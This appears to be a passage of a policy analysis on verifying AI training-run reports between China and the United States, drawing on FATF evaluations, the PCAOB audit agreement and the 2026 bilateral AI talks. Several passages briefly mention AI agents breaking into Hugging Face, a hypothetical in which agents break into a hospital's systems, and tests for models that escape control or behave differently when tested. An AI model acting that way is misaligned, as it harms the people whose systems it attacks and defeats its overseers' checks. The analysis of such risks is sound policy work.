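The provider can reveal part of the report and keep the rest secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many entries into a single hash. The owner can later reveal one entry and prove that it was in the original list without showing the others. The operator in Hohhot could therefore reveal the number of chips without revealing the site.

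Random challenges work much better for large sets of records than for small ones. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the chance that *k* random challenges find at least one false record, if a share *p* of the records is false, as

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 challenges, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records, even if there are billions of records. But if China submits 40 sealed training-run reports in a year and one is false, ten random challenges would have only a 25% chance of including the false one, and would let Washington read a quarter of the reports.

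Opening a report also proves only that nobody has changed it since the provider sealed it. The provider could have sealed a false report. To rule that out, an inspector needs evidence from the machines, and researchers have begun developing ways to provide it.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested one approach on real training runs of language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the model at every training step, and a checker occasionally replays a step to see whether it gives the recorded result. For the largest models, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. If the same held for a much larger model, the Wuhan company's run would take up to 19 days longer. Liu and Sharma designed the system to help researchers trust one another's published results. It relies on a protected program that runs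 on the developer's own computers, and they assume the developer cannot forge or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but a state intelligence service would have far more resources to break the program's protection.

Cankaya and colleagues propose to record evidence at the edge of the data centre instead. Optical splitters would copy all traffic entering and leaving, and a device would hash it and send only the hashes to the inspector. The operator would have to store all the original data and, if the inspector challenged a record, send the data to a separate, secure facility that could check it without showing it to the inspector. The two sides would not need to trust the same chip, a considerable advantage between China and the United States. So far this is a specification, although Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration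 device in a few months. The proposal also depends on physically monitoring the building to make sure no other cables or transmitters carry data out, which would bring back the inspectors both governments want to avoid.

*OVIG* (2026), another system for checking training by replaying parts of it, does not keep the data private during a dispute. A rival could raise disputes just to see the data, so an agreement would have to limit the number of disputes or send all disputed data to a neutral facility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates using training records to verify a treaty as still needing research and development. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round most technical checks until there is substantial further progress.

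Sealed reports also wouldn't detect a cluster that nobody has declared. To find one, Baker and colleagues suggest staff interviews and protected whistleblower channels, which need little new technology and could start much sooner. How well these worked would depend on how many people knew about the hidden run and how loyal they were. In China they would also need a legal exception, because an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret run in Hohhot could be prosecuted for espionage.

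## China's record in anti-money-laundering evaluations and similar regimes

Nobody can yet verify a foreign training-run report by technical means alone, so a government receiving one from Beijing would want to know how China has carried out similar commitments. The closest evidence comes from finance. Since joining FATF in 2007, China has passed most of the rules foreign evaluators asked for, though often years late, and the rules are stronger on paper than in how its banks and regulators have applied them. China also let American inspectors read Chinese audit papers after Congress threatened to push Chinese companies off US stock exchanges, and it exchanges bank-account data with foreign tax offices.

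### How FATF evaluates its members

A FATF evaluation produces two sets of ratings. The *technical compliance* ratings show how fully a country's laws and institutions meet each of the 40 recommendations, on a scale of compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. The *effectiveness* ratings show how well the system works in practice. They cover 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals can hide behind companies, each rated high, substantial, moderate or low. Under a similar scheme for compute, a country could be rated compliant because its law required training-run reports, but low on effectiveness because hardly any reports arrived.

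Expert assessors from other countries study the country's laws, spend two or three weeks there questioning regulators, police and banks, and draft a report that FATF's members debate and adopt. The assessors rely more on statistics, interviews and case studies than on individual customer files, so the country reveals few secrets to them.

FATF puts a country with weak results into enhanced follow-up, which means it must report back more often. The country can ask for better technical ratings when it changes its laws, and foreign experts judge the request. A Greek and a British expert judged China's request in 2020, according to FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2020). In 2021, one of the two experts came from the financial intelligence unit of Russia, whose FATF membership has since been suspended. A compute regime would need rules on who may assess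 whom, because Washington would be unlikely to accept a Russian assessor for Chinese data centres.

FATF can put countries with serious failings on one of two public lists. Countries on the milder one, often called the grey list, face increased monitoring. For the worst cases, FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures. These still applied to Iran and North Korea in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

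### China's 2019 ratings

Assessors visited China in July 2018, and FATF adopted their report in February 2019. The report rated China's effectiveness as substantial on three outcomes, moderate on four and low on four, with no "high" ratings. The table matches the assessed areas closest to a compute standard with the standard's duties that they resemble. It combines FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the People's Republic of China* (2019) with the latest technical ratings from *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2022).

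| Compute duty | Closest FATF area | Technical rating, 2019 | Technical rating, 2022 | Effectiveness, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the owners | Ownership of companies | Non-compliant | Partially compliant | Low |
| Check customers outside banking | Duties of estate agents, lawyers and other non-financial businesses | Non-compliant | Non-compliant | Low |
| Supervise those businesses | Supervision of non-financial businesses | Non-compliant | Non-compliant | Moderate overall, but only because of the financial sector |
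| Keep records | Record keeping by financial institutions | Compliant | Compliant | Low for preventive measures as a whole, though record keeping was among the better parts |
| Report to one's own government | Suspicious-transaction reports | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Low for reporting, moderate for the use of the information |
| Share abroad | Legal assistance and other cooperation | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Moderate |

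Anyone could look up a company's basic registration online, but the information was not always accurate. People could also get round the ownership rules fairly easily by registering a straw person, much as the founder in Shenzhen used her brother. Banks were supposed to identify the real owners but did so poorly.

Outside banking there was hardly any supervision. Non-financial businesses, such as estate agents, generally did not check their customers and filed almost no suspicious-transaction reports, and nobody had penalised any of them for it. Cloud companies and data centres would also be new to such duties, and MIIT would be new to supervising them. Small resellers are probably the most like estate agents. The large clouds are more like banks, because they are few and fear losing their licences.

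The problem with China's international cooperation was delay more than illegality. Chinese officials had to check that each foreign request for legal assistance was consistent with Chinese law, and FATF describes the result as "a very lengthy process", although officials could speed up urgent cases. Other countries gave mixed reports of cooperating with China.

China narrowly avoided a review for the grey list. In that round of evaluations, FATF reviewed a country if, among other tests, it was rated low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, or partially compliant or worse on at least 20 recommendations. China had eight such outcomes and 18 such recommendations. A few months later, China took over FATF's rotating presidency. The American think tank FDD (2019) objected that China had failed to stop criminals from laundering money through shell companies or to make lawyers and accountants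 follow the rules.

### Later ratings and a new law

China's technical ratings then improved quickly. In 2020, FATF raised three of them, for new technologies, the supervision of financial institutions, and guidance to businesses. In 2021 it raised six more, including those for the money-laundering offence and the financial intelligence unit, according to FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2021). In 2022 it raised two, for sanctions on weapons proliferation and for company ownership. The number of recommendations on which China was compliant or largely compliant rose from 22 to 31 of the 40. FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022) lists five partially compliant ratings and four non-compliant ones, of which three concern non-financial businesses and one concerns trusts. China remained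 in enhanced follow-up.

None of these reports examined effectiveness, and the ownership rating shows why that matters. FATF raised it in November 2022 because a regulation in force since that March required companies to report their owners. But the IMF's *Technical Note on Anti-Money Laundering/Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2025), which mostly describes the position in 2024, found that the ownership registry was still not fully operating. The detailed measures took effect only on 1 November 2024, two years after the upgrade. If evaluators of a compute standard looked only at legislation, China could get credit for training-run reports long before any provider filed one.

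In its 2022 rating, FATF also noted that China still had no measures on nominee shareholders, who hold shares on someone else's behalf, as a founder's brother might. A company with capital of up to 10 million yuan can also generally stay out of the registry if individuals own all its shares and it promises that nobody else controls it. A small front company renting compute for a hidden client could therefore avoid registration by making a false promise.

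Only the authorities and businesses with anti-money-laundering duties can use the registry. A cloud company normally has no such duties, so China would have to give it access or have a ministry run the check. Relying on the customer's bank instead looks less attractive because the IMF found that Chinese banks and payment companies still struggled with the concept of beneficial ownership.

The revised Anti-Money Laundering Law took effect on 1 January 2025, nearly six years after FATF adopted its report. It gives the ownership rules a firmer legal basis, raises penalties, and extends duties to property companies, accountants, law firms and dealers in precious metals when they handle certain transactions. As written, the law addresses the worst of the remaining failures, but FATF has not yet published a rating of it.

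The law also forbids banks to hand customer records to a foreign state that demands them directly without reciprocity or China's agreement, but banks may give foreign regulators summary information about compliance after reporting the request to the Chinese authorities. A similar rule could let a Chinese cloud company tell an international body how many large customers it had checked and how many checks had failed, without sending any customer's file.

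Penalties were rising before the new law. In 2019 FATF found that fines of about 41 million yuan a year did not deter institutions of that size. The central bank imposed 264 million yuan in fines in 2021 and 2.5 billion in 2023, according to the IMF. But payment companies accounted for 2.2 billion of the 2023 total, and fines on banks rose only from 223 million to 229 million yuan. The 295 banks fined in 2023 paid less than 800,000 yuan each on average.

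Some recent fines have been heavier. In September 2026 the central bank fined four lenders and their executives more than 50 million yuan, partly for money-laundering failings, according to Yicai Global's *China's Central Bank Fines Four Lenders for Anti-Money Laundering, Data Security Breaches*. It fined one large bank over 17 million yuan for breaches that had earned the bank less than 300 yuan. MIIT would need similar powers to fine cloud providers.

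### The evaluation now under way

FATF began its next evaluation of China in November 2025. Its *Calendrier d'évaluations* gives June 2026 as the possible date of the visit and February 2027 for the debate among members. As of December 2026, FATF has published no result. Under its *5th Round Procedures*, FATF adopts a roadmap of key actions for each country in this round, which should make it easier to see whether the country carried them out.

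The approaching visit seems to have hurried Chinese officials along. China Daily (2026) reported that the central bank named preparation for the evaluation as one of its main tasks for 2026. In January the bank and seven other agencies issued rules, effective 16 February (Caixin Global, 2026), that require institutions to freeze the assets of terrorists and sanctioned groups immediately. FATF had complained since 2019 that China had no proper legal basis for freezing these assets without delay. New rules on how banks identify beneficial owners also took effect in January. A compute standard could create the same pressure by announcing the date of each evaluation well in advance, though assessors would have little practice to examine if the rules were only a few months old.

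FATF also found gaps in US corporate transparency and in US regulation of non-financial professionals, according to *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF rated US ownership transparency "low" and put the country in enhanced follow-up. In August, the US Treasury permanently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to the government (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). If a common compute standard relied on national ownership registries, China could therefore provide one, while the United States largely could not.

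### Exchanging intelligence outside the Egmont Group

China does not appear to belong to the Egmont Group, the network of national financial intelligence units. In 2021, FATF still listed as a minor failing that China had not applied unconditionally to join, but FATF did not say what China's conditions were.

Taiwan is the most likely obstacle to mainland China joining the Egmont Group of financial intelligence units. Beijing normally objects to Taiwan's presence in international bodies, and the group gave Taiwan's unit its award for the best case of 2026. Beijing does not object to Macao or Hong Kong, which have their own units in the group. Macao's Financial Intelligence Office (2009) announced its admission to the group in May 2009.

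China exchanges information bilaterally instead. The China Anti-Money Laundering Monitoring and Analysis Centre, part of the central bank, signs memoranda with its foreign counterparts, including one in 2015 with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. These exchanges work, but unevenly. In 2019, FATF found that the centre sent far fewer requests abroad than it received, and advised China to answer foreign requests faster.

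Part of the difficulty was that the centre, another central bank office and 36 provincial branches all handled reports within China, and none had access to all the information. China later built a shared platform, and FATF raised its rating. Compute data is similarly scattered among MIIT, the National Data Administration and city platforms like Xiamen's, so a foreign partner would first need to know which office could give a complete answer.

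An international body for compute would face the question of Taiwan's membership sooner than Egmont did, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and the other members would want its records. A bilateral arrangement between Washington and Beijing would avoid that question, but each additional country would need its own agreement with China.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

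The audit case resembles compute more closely, because it gave a foreign government access to individual Chinese companies' files. Since 2002 US law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, to inspect every accounting firm that audits companies listed in the United States. For years China refused to let the board see audit papers held by firms on the mainland, citing state secrets and sovereignty. A 2013 memorandum set out how the board could request documents for particular investigations, but the board complained that it got too little cooperation.

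In 2020, after the coffee chain Luckin admitted that it had invented much of its sales, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, a company could lose its US listing if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. More than 150 Chinese companies were at risk of delisting. In December 2021, the PCAOB formally found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong.

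The US audit oversight board (PCAOB) and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete papers and interview staff. In return, Chinese regulators would pass on the documents and attend the interviews, and inspectors could view certain sensitive data but not take it away. Formally, China could inspect American firms on the same terms. More than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December 2022 the board announced that it had full access for the first time.

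The inspections were substantive enough to find serious faults. The board reviewed four audits by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC in Hong Kong, and found major deficiencies in seven of the eight. It said such results were not unusual for first inspections. In 2023 it fined PwC's two Chinese firms $7 million because staff had cheated on internal training tests. It had not reported any new obstruction by the end of 2024.

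The same governments had tried to cooperate on the same kind of papers in 2013 and largely failed, so the threat of losing listings probably made the difference. China could also remove that threat by complying.

But the most sensitive companies could leave. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would give up their New York listings. Once they delisted, their audit papers fell outside the regime. A developer with sensitive work could similarly move its training run to a site exempt from the compute standard. Hong Kong may also be a practical compromise on location. If Beijing allowed foreign inspectors to see compute records at all, it might prefer a reading room in Hong Kong to one in Guizhou or Washington.

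### Tax data without an American deadline

China exchanges tax data with less difficulty. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, banks identify customers who are tax residents of another country and report those accounts to the local tax authority, which sends the data to the customer's home country once a year. All participating countries use the same file format and the same fields: name, address, tax number, balance and income, plus the people who control certain companies.

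China ratified the underlying tax convention in 2015, issued rules for its banks in 2017 and began exchanging data in September 2018. The convention gives the State Taxation Administration a legal basis for sending foreign governments personal information that banks could not lawfully send themselves. It also restricts what the receiving country may do with the data, and Beijing would probably want a similar limit on compute records.

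China has a good reason to take part, since it receives data on its residents' accounts abroad. The data helps Chinese tax offices find foreign investment income, and they have recently become stricter about collecting tax on it. The United States is not part of the standard. It and China agreed in substance on a separate tax-data agreement in 2014 but appear never to have signed it.

China's exchange of tax data is weaker evidence for compute than it first looks, because China sends each country data about that country's own residents. Germany, for example, receives data about German residents with accounts in Shanghai. The equivalent for compute would be China telling the United States that an American company had trained a model in Guizhou, which would do China little harm. But the United States mostly wants to know about Chinese developers. The exchanged files are also confidential, so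 outsiders cannot easily tell how complete China's data is.

### Payments and training runs

In each of these regimes, a Chinese authority handles the records: the central bank for money laundering, the securities regulator and finance ministry for audits, and the tax administration for accounts. In return, China gets intelligence on criminals, access to American investors or tax revenue. A compute standard that sent reports through MIIT would also have a Chinese authority handle the records, but the benefit to China is less obvious. Outside pressure seems to matter most where the direct benefit is small or the information is sensitive, as with audits.

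The regimes also have different targets. Beijing wants to catch fraudsters and tax evaders, so honest reporting usually serves its purposes. But it supports large AI developers, and might protect one that had under-reported a training run. China's good technical ratings from FATF are therefore weaker evidence of how it would act on compute than its conduct over the audit papers, which belonged to companies it also wanted to protect.

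If a Shenzhen company pays a Singapore reseller $1 million, its Chinese bank sends the reseller's bank in Singapore a message with the payer, recipient, amount and date. Two institutions under different regulators then hold records that should match. If the company rents chips in Guizhou instead, the operator's usage record has no agreed format, and no institution abroad holds a matching record.

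Checking separate reports from the provider and the developer against the payment would make up some of the difference. But both reporters would be in China, and a developer that trains on its own compute may make no payment. A standard would also need a common reporting form, like the one for tax data, before anyone could compare China's performance with another country's.

Another problem is that FATF visits China only about every eight years, which is enough time for more than 30 consecutive 90-day training runs. Annual inspections like the PCAOB's would suit compute better. Inspectors would also have to check a sample of reports, since the registry shows that a law can exist long before it is put to use.

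Banks rely on foreign correspondent banks to make cross-border payments on their behalf. According to the IMF, a bank with serious money-laundering failings may lose these correspondents and face higher funding costs. Foreign banks often cut ties on their own initiative because they fear their regulators, so the penalty does not depend on a single government. A data centre in Guizhou that runs Huawei chips for Chinese customers has hardly any foreign partners to lose. Alibaba and Tencent have more at stake because they rent compute and serve customers abroad.

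The strongest available penalty for compute is to withhold advanced chips and remote access to them, but the November 2026 rule already restricts both for companies headquartered in China, whether or not they report honestly. Under the audit agreement, by contrast, Chinese companies kept their listings once the inspectors got in. Chip licences that depended on compliance would work more like that agreement, but the incentive to comply would weaken as Chinese chips improved, whereas Chinese companies that want American investors still need access to American markets.

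## Whether Beijing and Washington would accept mutual exposure

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has offered to show the other its companies' training runs, and an exchange of company reports looks very unlikely in the next year or two. Sharing a few records after an incident has better prospects because it could use a channel that both leaders have already accepted.

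### The AI talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side on AI. He didn't think the two governments would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an AI incident alert system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Bessent wanted protocols for risks such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026).

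Beijing and Washington have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government explained what would count as an incident or what a notice would contain. The Chinese commentator 王智远 (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, writes that Beijing insists on reciprocity and doesn't want one side to set the definition alone.

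He also connects the agreement with a near miss that CNN reported two days before the New York talks. In the spring, American military analysts used an AI chatbot to produce a report that wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear-weapon parts to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. Neither government has publicly linked the incident to the new channel. Records of training runs would not have helped, because the problem was how people used a finished model.

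In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

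By the American account, the main AI result of that meeting was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, carried by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, is more general. Xi calls for coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but neither Bessent nor the Chinese account mentions one.

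It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. Neither government appears to have published any results, and on 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described it as scheduled for that month.

### Beijing's reply to the November rule

China's commerce and foreign ministries both attacked the rule on 17 November. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it did not. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures", Xinhua reported.

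Neither ministry named a countermeasure, but rare earths are an obvious candidate. China restricted their export in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and Washington was still trying to get shipments back to appropriate levels in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The charge of long-arm jurisdiction could do more damage to a customer standard than a trade measure would. A formal finding against the rule under Decree 835 could stop Chinese companies from helping with data centres' ownership checks, which would make it hard for them to take part in a common standard that required the same information. Washington has a similar complaint about China. In July, Axios's *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) cited a source familiar with the trade talks who said China had adopted measures meant to deter lawful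 American national-security actions. The source did not name the measures, but Decree 835 fits the description.

Beijing threatened countermeasures two days before the leaders met, but it did not break off the AI talks. The next day Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Similarly, in September, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. China objected but still came to New York, as 王智远 notes.

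### What China proposes for AI governance

China's official proposals on AI governance are global. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for an international institution under the United Nations, an equal say for all countries and an end to unilateral coercion in the AI supply chain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Beijing would therefore probably want any compute standard to give developing countries a voice and to place some limit on chip restrictions.

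At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So far, a bilateral arrangement is the only kind that both governments have shown any interest in.

The most detailed Chinese ideas for the bilateral talks come from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes that the two countries agree on grades of AI risk and then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said there had been too little time in September to work out details. The proposal is a hint of official thinking and does not represent a government position, but a penalty for failing to report would go further than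 anything Bessent has described in public.

In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement in Beijing calling for domestic registration of AI models and training runs above set compute or capability thresholds. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. The statement is good evidence that the idea has respectable support in China. But it proposed that reports go to each country's own government, and it provides no evidence that anyone in China wants to send them to Washington.

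Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, thinks the next topic after incidents should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident notice works only after something has gone wrong. A training-run report would arrive even earlier.

### What Beijing would gain and risk

Beijing would learn the timing and size of American companies' largest training runs. It would also gain standing as a country that helps write the rules, which its global proposals suggest it values. But relief from chip controls would be worth much more to Chinese developers than either.

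The value of that relief to China depends on which chips Washington offers. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip they can buy with a licence, while China builds up its own chip industry. If so, easier H200 licences would not win much cooperation. Remote access to better chips abroad might, since Tencent and Alibaba have both complained about losing it. But Bessent considers restricting that access an achievement, and the two governments kept chip controls out of the September talks.

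In principle Bessent could link the two subjects, since he leads the AI talks and the Treasury helped write the November rule. The final rule could make licences easier to get for customers that identify themselves and report their runs, but nobody in the administration appears to have proposed this.

Beijing would have to weigh these gains against the risk of exposing its chip shortages and some of its state customers. Even a national total could hurt it. If Chinese training runs were small, Washington could conclude that the export controls were working and keep them. If the runs were large, members of Congress could conclude that chips were getting past the controls and demand tighter ones. A Chinese official who expects either total to be used to justify export controls has little reason to publish one.

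China's domestic politics are harder to observe. Developers that depend on foreign compute would benefit from a deal, but the military and security services would see mostly risk. Chinese chip makers might prefer that their customers not have easy access to Nvidia's chips. Xi could overrule any of them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters even if it starts small, because it shows Chinese officials that their leaders approve.

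### What Washington would gain and risk

Washington would get its first systematic view of runs on Huawei chips inside China, which it needs more as Chinese models catch up. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Bessent, however, thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind".

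If both are right, Chinese developers may have become more efficient, may be learning from American models through distillation, or may be using more foreign compute than Washington realises. Reports of their training runs would help to separate these explanations. A very small run behind a very good model would suggest efficiency or distillation, while a large run on Nvidia chips would raise questions about where the chips came from. Beijing would expect reports of large Nvidia runs to end up at BIS.

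The United States would have to expose its own leading companies in return. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would probably not welcome a rule that let Chinese officials know when they were training their next models. Bessent regards the companies' technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he would be unlikely to share anything that might shorten it.

Congress would be another obstacle. The administration would probably need legislation both to make American companies report and to let officials pass the reports to Beijing. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterms, but that may not make such legislation much easier to pass, because the House vote on the Remote Access Security Act showed that both parties favour restricting Chinese access to compute.

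Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the chip industry's best-known critic of the controls. Demands to tighten them have grown, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could try a framework first. California could require companies there to report training runs to a state agency, but the US Constitution does not let a state make an agreement with a foreign power without Congress's consent. California could therefore provide part of the domestic system, and perhaps publish a total, while leaving any exchange with Beijing to the federal government.

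### Reasons to expect no sharing

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at an October event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI. He thinks the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, and he would work on standards, principles and guidelines instead.

His point about data is partly circular, since reports on training runs would supply some of the missing data. The disagreement about risk is more serious. American officials worry about losing the lead and about Chinese models that help people carry out cyberattacks, while Chinese officials worry about being cut off from chips. A training-run report would do little to ease either side's fears and could make both worse.

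Earlier attempts at contact are also discouraging. An official dialogue on AI under President Biden met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreed channel is useless if one side doesn't answer. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has announced who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert.

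On this view, the dialogue will produce broad pledges like the one on military decisions, and perhaps some discussion of testing methods. Washington will keep tightening its controls, Beijing will respond with countermeasures, and neither country will share its compute records with the other.

### Reasons to expect a little

The more hopeful argument is for starting with a smaller request. Chan recommends "selective sharing", in which the two governments would begin with limited information about incidents that worry them, including material already public, and add to it over time, without having to negotiate a full list of required disclosures first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, also expects something short of cooperation but thinks technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. His examples are how to test whether a model could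 escape human control, and how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Both governments have their own reasons to discuss runaway agents. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management. A similar attack that started in one country and hit the other could look like a state operation, and the government where it started would want to prove quickly that it was not. That government might then benefit from telling the other which data centre the agents had used.

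Events in 2026 partly support this argument. The talks continued despite the distillation accusations, and the leaders met three days after Washington announced the November rule. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make relations more durable. But these contacts take time. The leaders agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade, and China's Commerce Ministry dates its first meeting to 13 November. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that an easy agreement could build some trust.

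Chan and Sheehan hoped the November exchange would lead to a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Chan considered both feasible. A named office on each side and an agreed definition of an incident would be signs of progress. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the summit produces neither, the sceptics will look more convincing.

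The evidence suggests that Beijing and Washington would probably accept incident notices but not company reports. The two governments have kept talking through serious disputes, but so far they have agreed only to measures that required them to give up little.

### Three packages

Each country would make compute providers identify large customers and report large training runs to its own government, and the two governments would not share the information. This is the easiest package for Beijing, which already collects much of the data and could order companies to report without consulting Washington. Beijing would have to extend the duty to the internal clusters of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and publish the rules so that outsiders could compare them with the American ones.

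Washington would find the same package harder to accept. It would have to impose a new duty on American companies while Trump is reluctant to add guardrails, and it would learn nothing directly about Chinese runs in exchange. Supporters in Congress would have to argue that the government needs to know about American runs regardless of what China shares. The package could still be a useful foundation, because companies must file reports before either government can share them.

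In an exchange of totals, each government would tell the other once a year how many training runs had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and their combined size. Suppose, with invented figures, that China reported 14 runs totalling 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the United States reported 40 runs totalling 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both governments would learn that American developers had used about 13 times as much compute, and that the average American run was almost five times as large. The totals would not show which company was ahead or when its next model was due.

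Beijing would have to accept that Washington might cite China's total in arguments about export controls, whether it was high or low. Washington would need a way to collect the American figure. A few companies account for most of the largest American runs, so it could ask them to report voluntarily, although a total covering so few developers would make each one's share easier to infer. Neither side could check the other's number without further access.

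**Disclosure after an incident.** Records would normally stay at home, and a short one would cross the border only if both governments recognised an incident. Suppose the Shenzhen company has finished its model and runs AI agents on the accelerators in Guizhou, and some of the agents break into an American hospital's computers:

1. Washington sends an alert through the channel, with the network addresses and times of the attack.
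2. MIIT asks the operator in Guizhou which customer was using those addresses. The operator must check before it deletes its logs.
3. Within, say, three days, Beijing replies with a fixed set of facts: whether the agents ran in a Chinese data centre, how many accelerators they used, whether the operator has cut off the customer, and whether copies of the model are running elsewhere.
4. MIIT keeps the company's name unless both governments agree that the investigation needs it.

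If a Californian company's agents attacked a platform in Hangzhou, Washington would owe Beijing the same answers.

Beijing would have to give standing approval for the fixed reply under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, or the channel would be too slow. Washington would have to keep the replies away from its sanctions and export-control officials. The Treasury enforces sanctions, which is a reason not to run the American end of the channel from there, even though Bessent negotiated it. Both governments would have to accept a joint definition of an incident, so that neither could invent an incident to find out who was renting compute. A short list of incidents would be safest at first, such as break-ins by autonomous agents and the theft of an advanced model.

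| Package | Beijing's main concession | Washington's main concession | What each learns about the other's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel duties | Reports from its largest developers' internal clusters, under published rules | A law that makes American companies report | Nothing directly |
| Exchange of totals | A figure that Washington could use to justify export controls | A way to collect American reports, and consent to release a total | The number and combined size of large runs |
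| Disclosure after an incident | Standing approval to send a short record abroad | A binding limit on using the record for sanctions or export controls | Facts about one customer's compute, after harm has occurred |

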